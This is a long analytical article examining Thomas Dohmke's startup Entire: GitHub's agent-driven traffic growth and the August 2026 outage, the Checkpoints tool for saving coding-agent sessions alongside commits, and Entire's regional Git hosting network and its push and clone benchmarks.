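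"Nothing about why" is too strong, because commit messages and pull request discussions record reasons when developers write them down. GitHub had also begun to keep agents' sessions. *Git with the times* (Dolezal, 2026) reports that GitHub's cloud agent puts a link to the session log in each commit message. On 26 January 2026, two weeks before Dohmke's announcement, GitHub introduced a tab that lists a repository's agent sessions. But a developer who clones the repository gets only the link, not the log.

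Dohmke claims that central hosts cannot cope with agent traffic. In February he complained that rate limits, which cap the number of requests a user can send in a given time, were leaving agents "choked and throttled". By July he was also predicting outages and slower agents if large fleets kept using centralised platforms. He wanted repositories to exist on many hosts, which he described as Git's "original promise".

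The July essay added that code should be able to stay in its own region, a point missing from the February announcement. A German company, for example, could store its code in Germany and still work with developers elsewhere. GitHub's regional storage already met part of this need. Entire opened a preview in July with regions in the United States, the EU and Australia, so the two companies offered much the same choice of regions.

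### An assembly line in three parts

Dohmke wanted to reorganise software development for a time when machines produce most of the code. He compared this change to carmakers replacing craft production with the moving assembly line. Axios quoted him as calling it an "agent assembly line".

The comparison fits automated testing better than it fits some code review. A car factory makes the same model thousands of times, so an inspector can measure each door against a fixed standard. Software takes almost no effort to copy, and developers write a change because they need something the program doesn't yet do. Automated tests are like the factory inspection because they also check against a fixed standard. But the reviewer in the online shop who asks whether the staff login should follow the customers' rule is raising a question for which nobody has set a standard yet.

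In February Dohmke divided the planned platform into three parts:

- **A Git-compatible database** would store the code together with its purpose, the constraints on it and the agents' reasoning. Developers could keep using ordinary Git commands.
- **A reasoning layer** would make that history available to every agent as shared memory. If one of the shop's ten agents learned that staff accounts must never lock during a night shift, the other nine could look it up.
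- **A new interface** would let people direct agents and approve their work without following every step.

Entire's *Vision* gives more ambitious targets for the same three parts. Developers would "review, approve, and deploy hundreds of changes per day" without feeling that they were the bottleneck. At the 15 minutes per review assumed earlier for the shop, a developer could review 32 changes in an eight-hour day. Reviewing 200 would leave less than two and a half minutes for each, so the plan works only if people stop reading most of the code.

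Entire also promised "four nines" of uptime, meaning the service would work at least 99.99% of the time. That allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

### What he had said at GitHub

In his farewell letter in August 2025, Dohmke told staff that GitHub had never been stronger. He predicted a billion developers working with billions of AI agents, and said their path had begun at GitHub. He listed the 64% rise in GitHub Actions minutes among the company's achievements. Six months later, however, he wrote that "the system is cracking", and growth of that kind had become part of the problem.

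His view of agents changed much less. He had already expected AI to write most code, and at GitHub he had let Copilot's customers choose among models from competing companies, as Entire now lets its customers choose among agents. In July 2026 he expected Git to last another 20 years. In the same essay he says programmers will need "deeper engineering judgment than ever before", though it is less clear how they would apply it to code they no longer look at.

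Dohmke, then, had changed his opinion of the platform he had run. His interests had changed too, since founding a rival gave him a reason not to praise GitHub. But the demands on GitHub had also changed. *An update on GitHub availability* (GitHub, 2026) dated the sharp acceleration in agents' work to the second half of December 2025. The company had begun a plan in October to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale.

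The surge also can't be why Dohmke left. He resigned four months before it began, though he may well have seen it coming.

### How much has GitHub's traffic grown?

GitHub's own figures are the best test of the claim about traffic, but they need some care. Three of them appear to form a single steep curve. The April update put commits at a peak of 1.4 billion a month. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) gave 2.9 billion. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) reported GitHub's September figure as 7.38 billion.

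| Period | Commits | GitHub's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 report, full year | 986 million | Up 25% on the year before |
| April 2026, one month | 1.4 billion | Peak so far |
| August 2026 update, one month | 2.9 billion | Up from 1.4 billion in April |
| September 2026, one month | 7.38 billion | More than five times September 2025 |

The September figure almost certainly counts something different from the April and August figures. If 7.38 billion was more than five times the total a year earlier, September 2025 had somewhat under 1.5 billion commits. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports a sixfold rise, which would put the earlier total at about 1.2 billion. Either way, if April's 1.4 billion was counted the same way, commits would have hardly grown in the seven months when GitHub says agents' work increased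 sharply.

The number of pushes also suggests this. GitHub recorded 3.35 billion pushes a month by the autumn. A push normally carries at least one new commit, so a total of 2.9 billion commits a few weeks earlier looks too small to cover the same activity. Neither the April nor the August update defines what it counts.

The 2025 total doesn't fit the September series either. Private DevOps' *AI Agents Broke GitHub and Gave Elon Musk a Shot at Owning* says the busiest month in that year's report had nearly 100 million commits, less than a tenth of what the newer count implies for September 2025. GitHub called the same 986 million "pushes" in the title of *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* and "commits" in the text.

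This makes one popular comparison doubtful. On 3 April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, compared 1 billion commits in 2025 with 275 million a week, "on pace for 14 billion this year", in a post that eddyg copied to the forum Hacker News. That suggests a fourteenfold increase, but much of it may come from a change in how commits are counted.

Growth within each series is more reliable. Commits doubled between April and August. In the year to September, commits grew five- or sixfold, pushes 4.9-fold, and merged pull requests and Actions runs about fourfold. That is a lot of growth for any service to absorb in a year, and it supports Dohmke's claim that agents have put central hosts under strain.

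The number of commits overstates the amount of finished work, though. "An agent in a tight loop commits or checkpoints after nearly every action," the GitHub engineer Brian Celenza wrote, in a passage Smith quotes. Total Git activity, most of which is reading rather than writing, slightly more than doubled in the eleven months to August 2026, when it reached 473.3 billion events. Less than 1% of those events are pushes, but pushes have grown much faster than the rest.

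GitHub names agents as the main driver, and its pull request figures support that. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40%, or 110 million, in September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) puts the number of agent-drafted pull requests in September at roughly six times March's. Those figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September, with agents' drafts accounting for a little over half of the increase. The rest came from people or from agents that GitHub didn't detect.

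Claw Times cites an earlier estimate with a similar March figure of 17 million agent pull requests, up from about 4 million in September 2025.

### The outage of 17 August 2026

On 17 August an outage at GitHub disrupted the website, logins, Actions, pull requests and Copilot. GitHub first reported that it lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, then later gave the figure as 7 hours and 35 minutes. An outage that long would use up almost nine years of the downtime that Entire's four nines (99.99% uptime) allow.

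GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, called it a capacity failure. Traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one American data centre failed to scale with it. He said the pressure came from commits doubling since April, but added that this "does not excuse these outages".

According to GitHub's August availability report (GitHub, 2026), a helper program handling network traffic for another service reached its limit and didn't scale up. Requests piled up until several load balancers, the machines that spread traffic among servers, could accept no more connections. Logins then failed across many services. A bug in some client software made it retry failed requests repeatedly, and the extra traffic slowed the recovery.

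Fedorov wrote that no "code or configuration change" had caused the outage. GitHub's status page, quoted by Hochstein (2026) in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, gives a "misconfigured policy" as the cause of the failure to scale. The policy monitored the main service but not the helper's limits. The two accounts are compatible because nobody had changed the policy that day; it was already misconfigured when the traffic peak exposed the problem.

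Heavy traffic and a mistake therefore both contributed, and GitHub's incidents more generally have had both kinds of cause. Of five incidents in August, three happened because services ran out of capacity, including a failure of Actions on 6 August that lasted more than ten hours. One of the other two began with a cloud database, and the other with an outside supplier of an AI model. In April, a bug unrelated to load, in the way GitHub combined queued pull requests, had undone earlier changes in 658 repositories.

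Dohmke's remedy would have helped only partly on 17 August. Agents could have kept fetching code from a copy of the repository on another host, but they would still have lost GitHub's logins, pull requests and automated checks until GitHub recovered. A new platform also has to keep its own versions of those services running.

### Are people running out of time to review?

Merged pull requests have grown about fourfold in a year, while the number of developers on GitHub has grown by perhaps a fifth. Registered accounts are a rough measure of available reviewers, but the gap is wide. To give each pull request as much attention as before, each person would have to spend about three times as long on review.

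Research supports the idea that review becomes a bottleneck. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed activity records from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, and their review times were 91% longer. The study was observational, so other differences between the teams may explain part of the result. Many of the developers also used coding assistants rather than agents.

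Reviewers accept most agent-written work, often after changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) examined about 456,000 pull requests by five agents and found that projects accepted agents' work less often than people's, though the agents were often faster. Developers may give agents different kinds of tasks from the ones they keep, so a lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean worse code.

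21CTO's *Git Is Unprepared for the AI Agent Coding Surge* reports an average of 10.83 problems in each AI-generated pull request and 6.45 in each human-written one. It attributes the figures to the research firm GitClear, but they match a December 2025 report by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. CodeRabbit used its own product to find problems in 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written without it. The problems range from security holes to untidy formatting, so a 68% higher count doesn't mean 68% more bugs.

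All of this research used agents from 2025. Today's agents are much better and probably make errors less often, but they also open many times more pull requests, so reviewers may face more faulty changes in total.

People do seem to be short of time for review, as Dohmke says, but the evidence for his conclusion is weaker. If agents' pull requests contain more problems than human ones, a team that stops reading them needs another reliable way to catch those problems, and the 2025 studies don't provide one. Bishop reports that Entire now promises to let teams merge code without reading every line, so much of the case for the platform depends on how well its automated reviewers work.

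### Would repairs to GitHub be enough?

Even if all four problems are real, they may call for repairs to existing forges rather than a new one. The August outage is a good example. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who had written about overload protection at Google, argued in a comment reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) that no system has infinite capacity. In his view, GitHub's real fault was that it collapsed when demand exceeded its capacity, instead of only getting somewhat worse. He thought it should reject the least important requests first, stop clients from retrying them, and keep one customer's overload from affecting the others. He had described such techniques nearly a decade earlier, and he believed most large internet services had since adopted them.

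In response, GitHub began several of these measures: limiting retries, separating critical systems and correcting the rules for adding capacity. None of them requires a new platform or a network of many hosts.

Orosz, an investor in Entire, also asked in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* why AI traffic had broken GitHub and not other vendors. If central hosting were the cause, other central hosts should have failed too, unless they receive far less of this traffic. They may, given GitHub's size, but then the problem is GitHub's size and doesn't yet affect everybody.

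Dolezal's objection is more practical: changing hosts "won't necessarily fix the part that's slowing you down". A team whose agents wait for files should look at how it copies and stores them, which it can often speed up without changing hosts. A team that can't tell why an agent changed something needs the agent's instructions and test results. Faster hosting won't help it understand the change or decide whether it is safe to merge.

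In the February announcement, Dohmke said the present system "cannot be retrofitted for what's ahead". He argued that the whole process had to change because planning, repositories and pull requests all date from a time when people worked with other people. If he is right, speeding up one step just moves the queue to the next. Smith describes a similar problem, in which faster commits leave teams with higher CI bills, longer review queues and what the analyst Mitch Ashley calls "verification debt", code that enters a project faster than anyone can check it.

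GitHub's storage design partly supports Dohmke's argument. GitHub keeps five full copies of each repository by default, and every copy takes part in every write, so a push is only as fast as the slowest copy. Adding copies helps the many agents and CI runs that read the code, but it slows writes. More hardware can't remove this conflict because it comes from the design. GitHub evidently agrees, since it is replacing the design and reports up to 35 times as much write capacity in internal tests. If the replacement works as well in daily use, GitHub will have fixed, within its existing platform, the weakness that Dohmke's traffic argument depends on.

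Code review is a better argument for a new platform than server capacity, because adding servers doesn't give people more time to read code. But a new platform is one of several options. GitHub can also add automated reviewers to pull requests, as it has begun to do with Copilot, and its customers wouldn't have to move.

Some heavy users have decided that repairs aren't enough. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, describes a laboratory whose merges rose to more than 30,000 a day by September. Its engineers built a replacement for Git in five months. That supports Dohmke's view that agents can outgrow existing tools, but a laboratory with a single enormous codebase is far from a typical customer, and it gave up Git, which Dohmke has chosen to keep. By contrast, Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, defended Git and blamed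 the services around it, according to 21CTO. He moved his open-source project Ghostty off GitHub because of frequent interruptions and slow pull requests.

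## How does Entire record what an agent did and why?

Entire's first product, an open-source command-line tool, addresses Dohmke's complaint that an agent's reasons disappear when its session closes. Dohmke released it on 10 February 2026, the day he announced the company. Its main feature, Checkpoints, saves each agent session in the project's Git repository and links it to the commit the session produced.

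### From the first command to the saved session

A developer turns the tool on by running `entire enable` inside a repository. This installs hooks, which are commands that another program runs automatically at certain moments. Some hooks go into the coding agent's settings and run during a session. Others go into Git and run when somebody commits or pushes.

Danjou's *How Entire Works Under the Hood* is an early account of what happens next, by a programmer who had Claude Code read the tool's source code and explain it. When Claude Code is the agent, Entire installs seven agent hooks, and a session runs like this:

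1. When the session starts, a hook tells the tool to begin tracking it.
2. When the developer enters a prompt, a hook runs before the agent does anything. The tool compares the files with its last snapshot to find the edits the developer has made by hand since the agent last worked.
3. When the agent stops, a hook gives the tool the session's identifier and the location of Claude Code's own log, which contains every message, tool call and response. The tool reads the prompts, changed files and token use from that log, then saves a snapshot of the project on a temporary branch.
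4. When the developer or the agent commits, Git hooks add a checkpoint identifier to the commit message and copy the session data into permanent storage.
5. When somebody pushes the commit, another Git hook pushes the checkpoint too.

The temporary branches, which Entire calls shadow branches, exist only on the developer's machine. They let the tool save unfinished work without adding commits to the branch the developer is using. Git stores identical files only once, so each snapshot needs extra space only for changed files. According to Entire's security documentation, the tool deletes these branches after a successful push if the session ended cleanly.

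At first, developers could also use a command to return to an earlier snapshot when an agent went wrong. By mid-2026 Entire had marked that command for removal, though developers can still reload a saved session and continue it.

The line in the commit message, known in Git as a trailer, looks like `Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7`. A developer can use the identifier to find the session for a commit, or search the commit messages for it to find the commit for a session.

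Entire's *Overview* lists what a checkpoint holds besides its link to the commit:

- the transcript of the session, or of several sessions if more than one contributed
- the developer's prompts
- the agent's tool calls
- the names of the files it touched
- the number of tokens it used, if the agent supplies that figure
- an estimate of how much of the change came from the agent and how much from a person

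In Danjou's example, the agent wrote 150 lines, and the developer added 25 and modified 10 of the agent's. The tool estimates the agent's share at 85.7%, or 150 of 175 lines, so the 10 lines that the developer modified don't reduce it.

### A new way to store checkpoints

Danjou and most other early writers describe a single permanent branch, `entire/checkpoints/v1`, which holds every checkpoint in the repository. It shares no history with the code, so checkpoints never appear among a project's ordinary commits. Several of Entire's help pages still describe checkpoints as stored there.

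That is no longer true for new users. On 15 July, Entire's *Introducing Ref-Based Checkpoint Storage* (2026) announced an alternative that gives each checkpoint its own ref, a named pointer inside the repository (a branch is one kind of ref). This became the default in version 0.10.0, according to Entire's *Checkpoint Storage*. Repositories already using the tool keep the shared branch until somebody switches them, and the tool can read both formats.

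Separate refs let agents push without competing to update the same branch. With a shared branch, a push fails if someone else has updated the branch since the tool last fetched it, and the tool must fetch the new version, merge the two and try again. If the online shop's ten agents all pushed at once and one succeeded in each round, they would need 55 attempts (10 + 9 + ... + 1) with a shared branch, but only ten with separate refs. Entire's first design thus had a small version of the problem Dohmke complained about on central hosts, where many agents compete for one shared resource.

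### Tracing a retry limit back to its session

In Dolezal's example, the code alone doesn't show why an agent changed the number of times a program retries a failed request.

Suppose the online shop retries a card payment up to five times when the card processor doesn't answer. The limit used to be three. A developer wants to know why the limit was raised before changing it back, but the commit message reads only "Make checkout more reliable".

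The developer types `entire blame checkout.py --line 42`. The output names the agent, the person who made the commit and the checkpoint. Next, `entire why checkout.py:42` shows the original prompt: "Customers get an error when the card processor is slow. Fix it." The developer then opens the session with `entire checkpoint explain` and the checkpoint's identifier. The transcript shows that the agent simulated a slow processor in a test, which failed with three retries and passed with five, but that it never tried four.

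Customers had a real problem, but nobody had asked for five retries, so the developer can try four and run the same test.

The session may still lack the most important information. If each attempt can take ten seconds, the first attempt and five retries can keep a customer waiting for a minute, up from 40 seconds with three retries. The developer can't tell from the log whether anyone considered waiting times unless the prompt or the agent mentioned them.

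Entire's tutorial *Investigate Why Code Exists* shows a similar gap. It uses a sample game whose leaderboard players can open from a menu or directly at its own web address. The tools trace the direct route to a prompt that asked for it. An experimental add-on, `entire investigate`, then has an agent examine the related code, and the agent concludes that the route is intentional. The tutorial's instructions also ask which users or demonstrations need the route, but the printed finding doesn't identify any, and the prompt records only what the developer wanted.

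### What Entire Blame can and cannot attribute

Git's `blame` command lists who last changed each line of a file and in which commit. Entire (2026) announced its own version on 30 June, which it had first released as an experiment. Entire's version adds the agent, the model and the checkpoint, and labels each line AI, MX (mixed) or HU (human).

The labels describe the commit that introduced a line, so a line that a developer corrects by hand still carries the AI label if Entire attributes the commit to an agent. The HU label means only that the commit has no checkpoint data attributing it to an agent, according to Entire's FAQ. An agent's work will therefore be labeled as human if Entire was switched off at the time.

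Entire has decided not to keep a permanent record of each line's author, because later edits move, split and combine lines. Its software would have to correct the record every time someone rewrote the history, including on other companies' websites. Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, says that checkpoints include "line-level attribution", which refers to a count the tool makes when the developer commits and doesn't follow the lines afterwards.

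A team can use Entire Blame to find the session behind a suspicious line of code. The team shouldn't use the labels to calculate how much of its software AI wrote, especially if some developers use agents that Entire doesn't support.

### More agents, search and "Continuous Memory"

Checkpoints launched with support for Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. By mid-2026 Entire had added Codex, Cursor, OpenCode, Pi, Factory AI's Droid and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Copilot support covers only the command-line version, so Copilot sessions in a code editor or on GitHub's website don't produce checkpoints.

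Developers can also search old sessions by exact phrase or by meaning, according to Entire's *Review in CLI*. This helps when they remember a discussion but not the line of code that came out of it. *The Git forge for agents*, on Entire's website, advertises a broader search that covers code, commits and sessions in one query. It also promotes "Continuous Memory", which the company says will turn a repository into "a multi-agent brain".

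The best-documented part of this memory, entire-graph, maps the code rather than storing sessions. The map shows functions, classes and other parts of the code, including which ones call which. Before changing the shop's retry function, for example, an agent could use the map to find that refunds use it too. The tool contains no language model and runs on the developer's own machine, and the same commit always produces the same map. It can also list the functions that changed in the commit behind a checkpoint, which connects the map to the session record.

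Entire (2026) describes entire-brain, the other tool, as a store that can take in this map. The map could give such a store a stable way to refer to each function, even after ordinary edits. An agent could then attach what it learned in one session to the right code in the next, but this is a plan for memory and doesn't show that the memory works.

In Entire's own test of the map, entire-graph correctly answered 94% of 283 questions about code in 21 repositories, such as where a function is defined. A competing tool, codebase-memory-mcp, answered 68% correctly. Entire warns that entire-graph's record of which functions call which is partly guesswork.

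In its most striking comparison, answering five questions about one central part of Redis, a widely used database, took about 2,300 tokens with the map and about 654,000 without it, a 283-fold saving. But the figure without the map assumes that the agent reads all 23 relevant files in full, whereas a competent agent would search them for the right passages. In the documentation for entire-graph, also called Entire's *Overview*, Entire promises savings of "up to 71%", or a little over threefold, which is a more plausible upper limit for everyday work.

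### Do session logs explain a change?

In July, Dohmke called the importance of session logs a "hypothesis". He also predicted "far faster review periods", but neither he nor Scarlett, in her account of the tool, gave any measurements of the benefits. Entire's published tests cover the map of the code, so they don't show whether old sessions help.

Agents could plausibly learn from one another's sessions, as Dohmke argues. But an agent has to find the right session first, and reading each transcript uses tokens. Old sessions can also mislead. A log from March might include a rule against retrying a payment more than three times, which applied to a card processor the shop has since replaced. The agent would need to check the old advice against the current code, which uses up part of the saving.

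Scarlett proposes "intent review", in which the reviewer reads the original prompt and the main decisions, then chooses which parts of the code to examine closely. This should help most when the code does something other than what the developer asked for. For example, if the prompt was to fix the login page and the agent also changed the payment code, a reviewer can spot the mismatch quickly.

A session log helps reviewers much less when the request was wrong, because the code then matches the prompt. The full transcript of a long session can also take longer to read than the change it produced, so a hurried reviewer will probably rely on a summary. A fair test would give reviewers changes with known mistakes, supply session logs for only half of the changes, and compare both review time and the number of mistakes found, because faster review would be a poor result if reviewers missed more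 mistakes.

The prompts, commands and test results in the transcript show what a person asked for and what the agent did. The model's explanation of its own choice is weaker evidence. A model generates the sentence "I raised the limit because the processor is slow" in much the same way as it generates code, and Entire's tool saves that sentence without checking whether the reason influenced the edit. The model may have raised the limit to five because that number is common in similar programs.

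The developer in the retry example can still partly check the model's explanation. The test failed with three retries and passed with five, so the new limit solved the problem in the test, whatever led the model to choose it. If the agent had run no test, the developer would have only the explanation. An AI-written summary is further removed from the evidence, because it is a model's description of what it or another model wrote about the work.

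The record can also be incomplete. Dohmke described it at launch as "a complete, append-only audit log", but Entire's *Checkpoints* explains how to add a session afterwards if the hooks were missing or failed to run. Developers can delete the trailer before they commit, and a failed upload of the checkpoint doesn't stop the code from reaching the server. These choices are sensible for a tool that shouldn't interrupt people's work, but they make it less suitable for the banks and hospitals that Cherry Ventures hoped would become customers, since an auditor needs to know that nothing is missing.

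### Who can read the prompts?

Anyone who can read the repository can read its checkpoints. If the repository is public, so are the prompts, the agent's replies and any file contents or command output in the transcript, except what the tool manages to remove. Developers may not expect this, because they often write more freely to an agent than in a commit message. They might paste in a customer's complaint, mention an unannounced product or criticise a colleague's code.

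Entire advertises sessions as "Private by design" on its website, but in its security documentation it advises users to treat automatic redaction as "a safety net rather than a guarantee". Redaction replaces sensitive text before the tool saves it. The software looks for known formats, such as those of common access keys, and for strings of characters that seem too random to be ordinary words. A short password like "summer26" can escape both checks. The software doesn't examine images, so a screenshot of a customer's account goes to the server unchanged.

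Detection of personal data, such as email addresses, is off by default. Users can also add a language model from OpenAI that finds names, addresses and account numbers the simpler rules miss. But in version 0.10.2, this model works only with the old shared branch. New repositories use separate refs by default, so their checkpoints reach the server without this extra check.

The temporary branches carry another risk because they contain unredacted copies of the source files. Entire never pushes these branches and warns developers not to push them manually.

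A team can keep its checkpoints on the developer's machine, but then colleagues can't use them. It can also send them to a separate private repository, which is useful for a project whose code is public. Outside contributors to such a project usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository on the server. Their sessions go to the fork instead of the private repository, according to Entire's *Checkpoints* page, and are therefore public if the fork is public.

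Entire also says it runs no service that receives transcripts, since checkpoints go wherever the team pushes its code. They go to GitHub's servers if the team uses GitHub, and to Entire's servers if the team moves its code to Entire's new platform.

### Could a short script do the same?

Danjou had already built a tool for himself that does part of what Checkpoints does. After a restart, he couldn't resume a Claude Code session and no longer knew what the agent had been told, so he wrote a hook that adds the session's identifier to each commit. In *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git*, he calls the hook "duct tape". It lets him trace a commit to a conversation, but it doesn't save the conversation or handle work that spans several sessions.

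The link is easy to reproduce, but a team would also have to store the transcripts, remove secrets from them, and keep up with the different log formats of eight agents. None of that requires a new invention, but most teams would rather leave the maintenance to someone else, especially since Entire's tool is free.

Git also has a feature called notes, which attaches text to a commit without changing it. Entire gives three reasons for not using it: an ordinary push doesn't upload notes, code hosts support them inconsistently, and each note is tied to one commit identifier. That identifier changes whenever somebody edits the commit or moves it elsewhere in the history, which can detach the note from the commit.

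The point about pushes has become weaker, because Entire's new refs also need a special push. Entire's hook handles that push, and a script could do the same for notes. The point about identifiers is stronger, because a trailer is part of the commit message and normally moves with it.

Squashing a pull request, which combines its commits into one, can break the link a trailer provides. Danjou warned that it does, while Scarlett lists squashing among the operations the link can survive. The result depends on whether the new commit message includes the old ones. GitLab, a rival forge, leaves them out by default, so its users have to change a setting to keep the link. The sessions remain in storage either way, but if the trailer is lost, a developer can't use it to find them from the combined commit.

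Danjou's larger doubt is whether anyone will need these records once agents work without supervision. An agent might work out the reasons again from the code, and a person who never touched the code may not care which model wrote each line. But he also considers that a company may need a record most when nobody supervised the agent. The retry example favours keeping a record, because a future agent could see that the limit is five and run its own tests, but it couldn't recover the customers' complaint from the code.

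## How does Entire host code, and is it as fast as it says?

Checkpoints work with any host, but Entire needed its own servers to get around GitHub's rate limits. On 8 July 2026 it opened a preview of a Git network that held mirrors, which are synchronised copies of repositories whose originals stay on GitHub. Since 26 October it has also hosted repositories that have no original on GitHub.

### One clone and two kinds of push

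Suppose the online shop keeps its code on GitHub and runs its ten agents on cloud machines in Frankfurt. An administrator installs Entire's GitHub app, gives it access to the repository and picks one or more regions. Entire then creates a mirror in each region. During the July preview, an organisation could add up to ten repositories, according to the company's 13 July newsletter (Entire (2026)).

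An agent that clones from the Frankfurt mirror downloads everything from Entire's servers, so even a thousand clones use none of the shop's GitHub allowance. Large repositories benefit most. Datadog, whose chief executive is an investor in Entire, found that a single fetch from a large repository could take several seconds of a server's processor time, and that hundreds of CI jobs would fetch from the same few servers at once.

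The mirror still depends on GitHub for new commits. In August, Entire (2026) advertised "instant" synchronisation and confirmed that GitHub remained the source of truth, but gave no figure for the delay. An agent that clones just before an update arrives starts from an old commit and may have to merge the newer work before it can push.

When the agent has fixed the login code, it can push to a branch that also exists on GitHub. Entire must forward those commits to GitHub, which holds the official copy. Dohmke (2026) wrote in *An Entirely New Git Hosting Network* that such a push "will be as fast as GitHub allows". If GitHub slows the shop down, the agent waits just as it would without a mirror.

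The agent can instead push to a branch whose name begins with `entire/unmirrored/`. Entire keeps that branch in the region that received it and doesn't send it to GitHub, so GitHub's limits don't apply. The agent can also keep pushing there while GitHub is down.

| Operation | GitHub's part in it | Whose speed limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Clone from a mirror | None during the download | Entire's |
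| Push to a GitHub-backed branch | Must accept the commits | GitHub's |
| Push to an Entire-only branch | None | Entire's |

The drawback is that GitHub can't test or review a branch it never receives, so somebody has to push the finished work to a GitHub-backed branch before the team can open a pull request. If each of the ten agents pushes 50 times while working and once at the end, GitHub gets 10 pushes instead of 510. For the login fixes, where each agent pushed only twice, the reduction would hardly be worth the extra step.

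### How the network stores a push

Dohmke describes the network as a global control plane and a set of regional data planes. The control plane identifies users and determines what they may open and which region holds each repository. The data planes store the code. A company that chooses only the European region therefore keeps its repository there, but the global control plane still manages access to it.

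Within a region, a push has two steps. The agent first uploads new objects, such as changed files and commits. Git gives different contents different identifiers, so two agents' uploads don't overwrite each other, and Entire can spread them over many machines. The server then moves the branch's pointer from the old commit to the new one, and agents can conflict at this step.

Suppose two agents clone the shop's repository while the main branch points to commit A. One makes commit B, the other makes commit C, and both push to the main branch at the same moment. Each push is a request to move the branch's pointer from A to the new commit. Under a rule called compare-and-set, the server checks that the pointer is still at A and moves it in a single step that nothing can interrupt. If the request for B arrives first, the pointer moves to B, and the request for C fails because the pointer is no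 longer at A. The agent that made C then has to fetch B, combine it with its own work and push again.

Without the check, the pointer would have moved to C, and B would have disappeared from the branch even though the server had reported success to both agents. SmolForge, another new forge, makes the same check with one database command that updates a branch only if the stored commit matches the one the agent started from.

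With more machines, the system can handle more uploads, but pushes to the same branch still have to happen one at a time. Dohmke therefore recommends the design for "branch-parallel" work, in which each agent has its own branch.

Entire also copies each write to several availability zones, which are separate data centres within a region, so that a repository survives the loss of one. A server that has fallen behind fetches only the data it lacks from the others. In one of the company's tests, this cut a repair from 92 objects to 6. Since August, a server about to go out of service has redirected requests for a repository's branches instead of refusing them.

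Dohmke's description leaves out how many copies must confirm a push before the agent is told it succeeded. That number affects speed and safety. GitHub (2021) described briefly locking all five of its copies to update a branch, which takes time. Entire's repair process suggests that a push can succeed before every copy is up to date. That would make pushes faster, but the safety of a newly pushed commit would then depend on how many copies had it.

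### Repositories without GitHub

With native hosting, the repository's official copy is on Entire, and no branch needs a special name to avoid GitHub's limits. The waiting list from July had gone, and Cornelißen reported two days after the October opening that anyone could sign up, though the service was still a preview.

Customers who leave GitHub also lose its automated checks, so Entire connects to outside CI companies. One of them, Depot, announced its support on the day of the opening. In *Depot CI is now available in Entire*, Galbraith (2026) invited customers to move their code from GitHub and run their tests with Depot.

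Entire offers four regions, with servers in Ohio, Frankfurt, Sydney and Mumbai. It added Mumbai on 27 July (Entire, 2026). Its website also shows Singapore and São Paulo, but not among the regions "available today".

The same website gives an example of a repository with its primary region in Ohio and mirrors in the other three. An agent in Sydney could clone that repository from a nearby mirror, but its pushes would presumably still have to cross the Pacific, because the server needs one place to compare and move a branch's pointer.

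### The July speed tests

Entire published three results with the preview, along with most of the conditions behind them.

In the cloning test, 200 simulated clients in Frankfurt, Paris, London and Dublin repeatedly copied one repository for about three minutes. Entire reported about 570,000 clones an hour, or 158 a second. Each client completed a clone roughly every 1.3 seconds. The hourly figure is a projection, since a three-minute test at that rate would produce about 28,500 clones.

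The clients made shallow clones, which leave out most or all of a repository's history. CI jobs often do the same, so the test is realistic for them. It is less relevant to an agent that searches old commits to find out why somebody changed a line.

In the pushing test, 128 simulated agents sent changes for two minutes and reached 586 pushes a second. If each agent waited for one push to finish before starting the next, a push took about 0.22 seconds. Each push contained one to ten 2-kilobyte files, so the servers received less than 12 megabytes of new files a second. The test therefore measured how the servers handle many small pushes, but barely tested how they handle large ones.

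Entire described this result as 586 pushes a second "to a single repository or branch". The test supports the claim for a single repository but not for a single branch, because each agent pushed to its own branch. If all 128 agents had shared one branch, the server would have had to finish a pointer update every 1.7 milliseconds to sustain that rate, and agents whose pushes were beaten by another's would have had to retry. The repository was also native to Entire, a point the company repeated when it opened the Indian region, adding that mirrors speed up cloning and pulling.

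The third test mixed cloning and pushing. Each of 128 agents repeatedly made a shallow clone and then pushed five times. Together they completed about 470 operations a second, with a median delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds. Five of every six operations were pushes, so the median mostly reflects push times. If the agents never paused, each round took about 1.6 seconds. Five typical pushes would account for less than 0.3 seconds of that, leaving about 1.3 seconds for the clone and any preparation, about the same as in the cloning test.

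The announcement doesn't give the repository size for any of the three tests. For cloning, that is the most important omission, because a small project takes far less time to send than a large one. SmolForge published an unflattering example from its own service. Before a build could run its first command, the forge spent 124 seconds going through 4,537 Git objects, 305 seconds transferring a 482-megabyte archive and 10 seconds unpacking it. Confirming that it had the right commit took only 36 milliseconds, so a benchmark of that step alone would have left out nearly all of the delay.

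### "Up to 89× faster"

Entire measured its pushes with ForgeMark, an open-source program it released in July. ForgeMark sends many pushes at once to a forge and records how many the forge accepts per second and how long they take. It works with any forge that supports Git's usual web protocol, so Entire could run it against competitors too.

The website for the October platform has a newer chart of ForgeMark results, in which Entire compares itself with four other hosts. Cursor's hosting service, Origin, is a newcomer, and so is Pierre.

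| Service | Pushes per second | Entire's result as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Entire | 418 | 1 |
| Cursor | 65 | 6.4 |
| Pierre | 15 | 28 |
| GitLab | 10 | 42 |
| GitHub | 4.7 | 89 |

The advertised "up to 89×" compares Entire with the slowest of the four (418 divided by 4.7). Entire's advantage over Cursor, the fastest of the four, is about six times.

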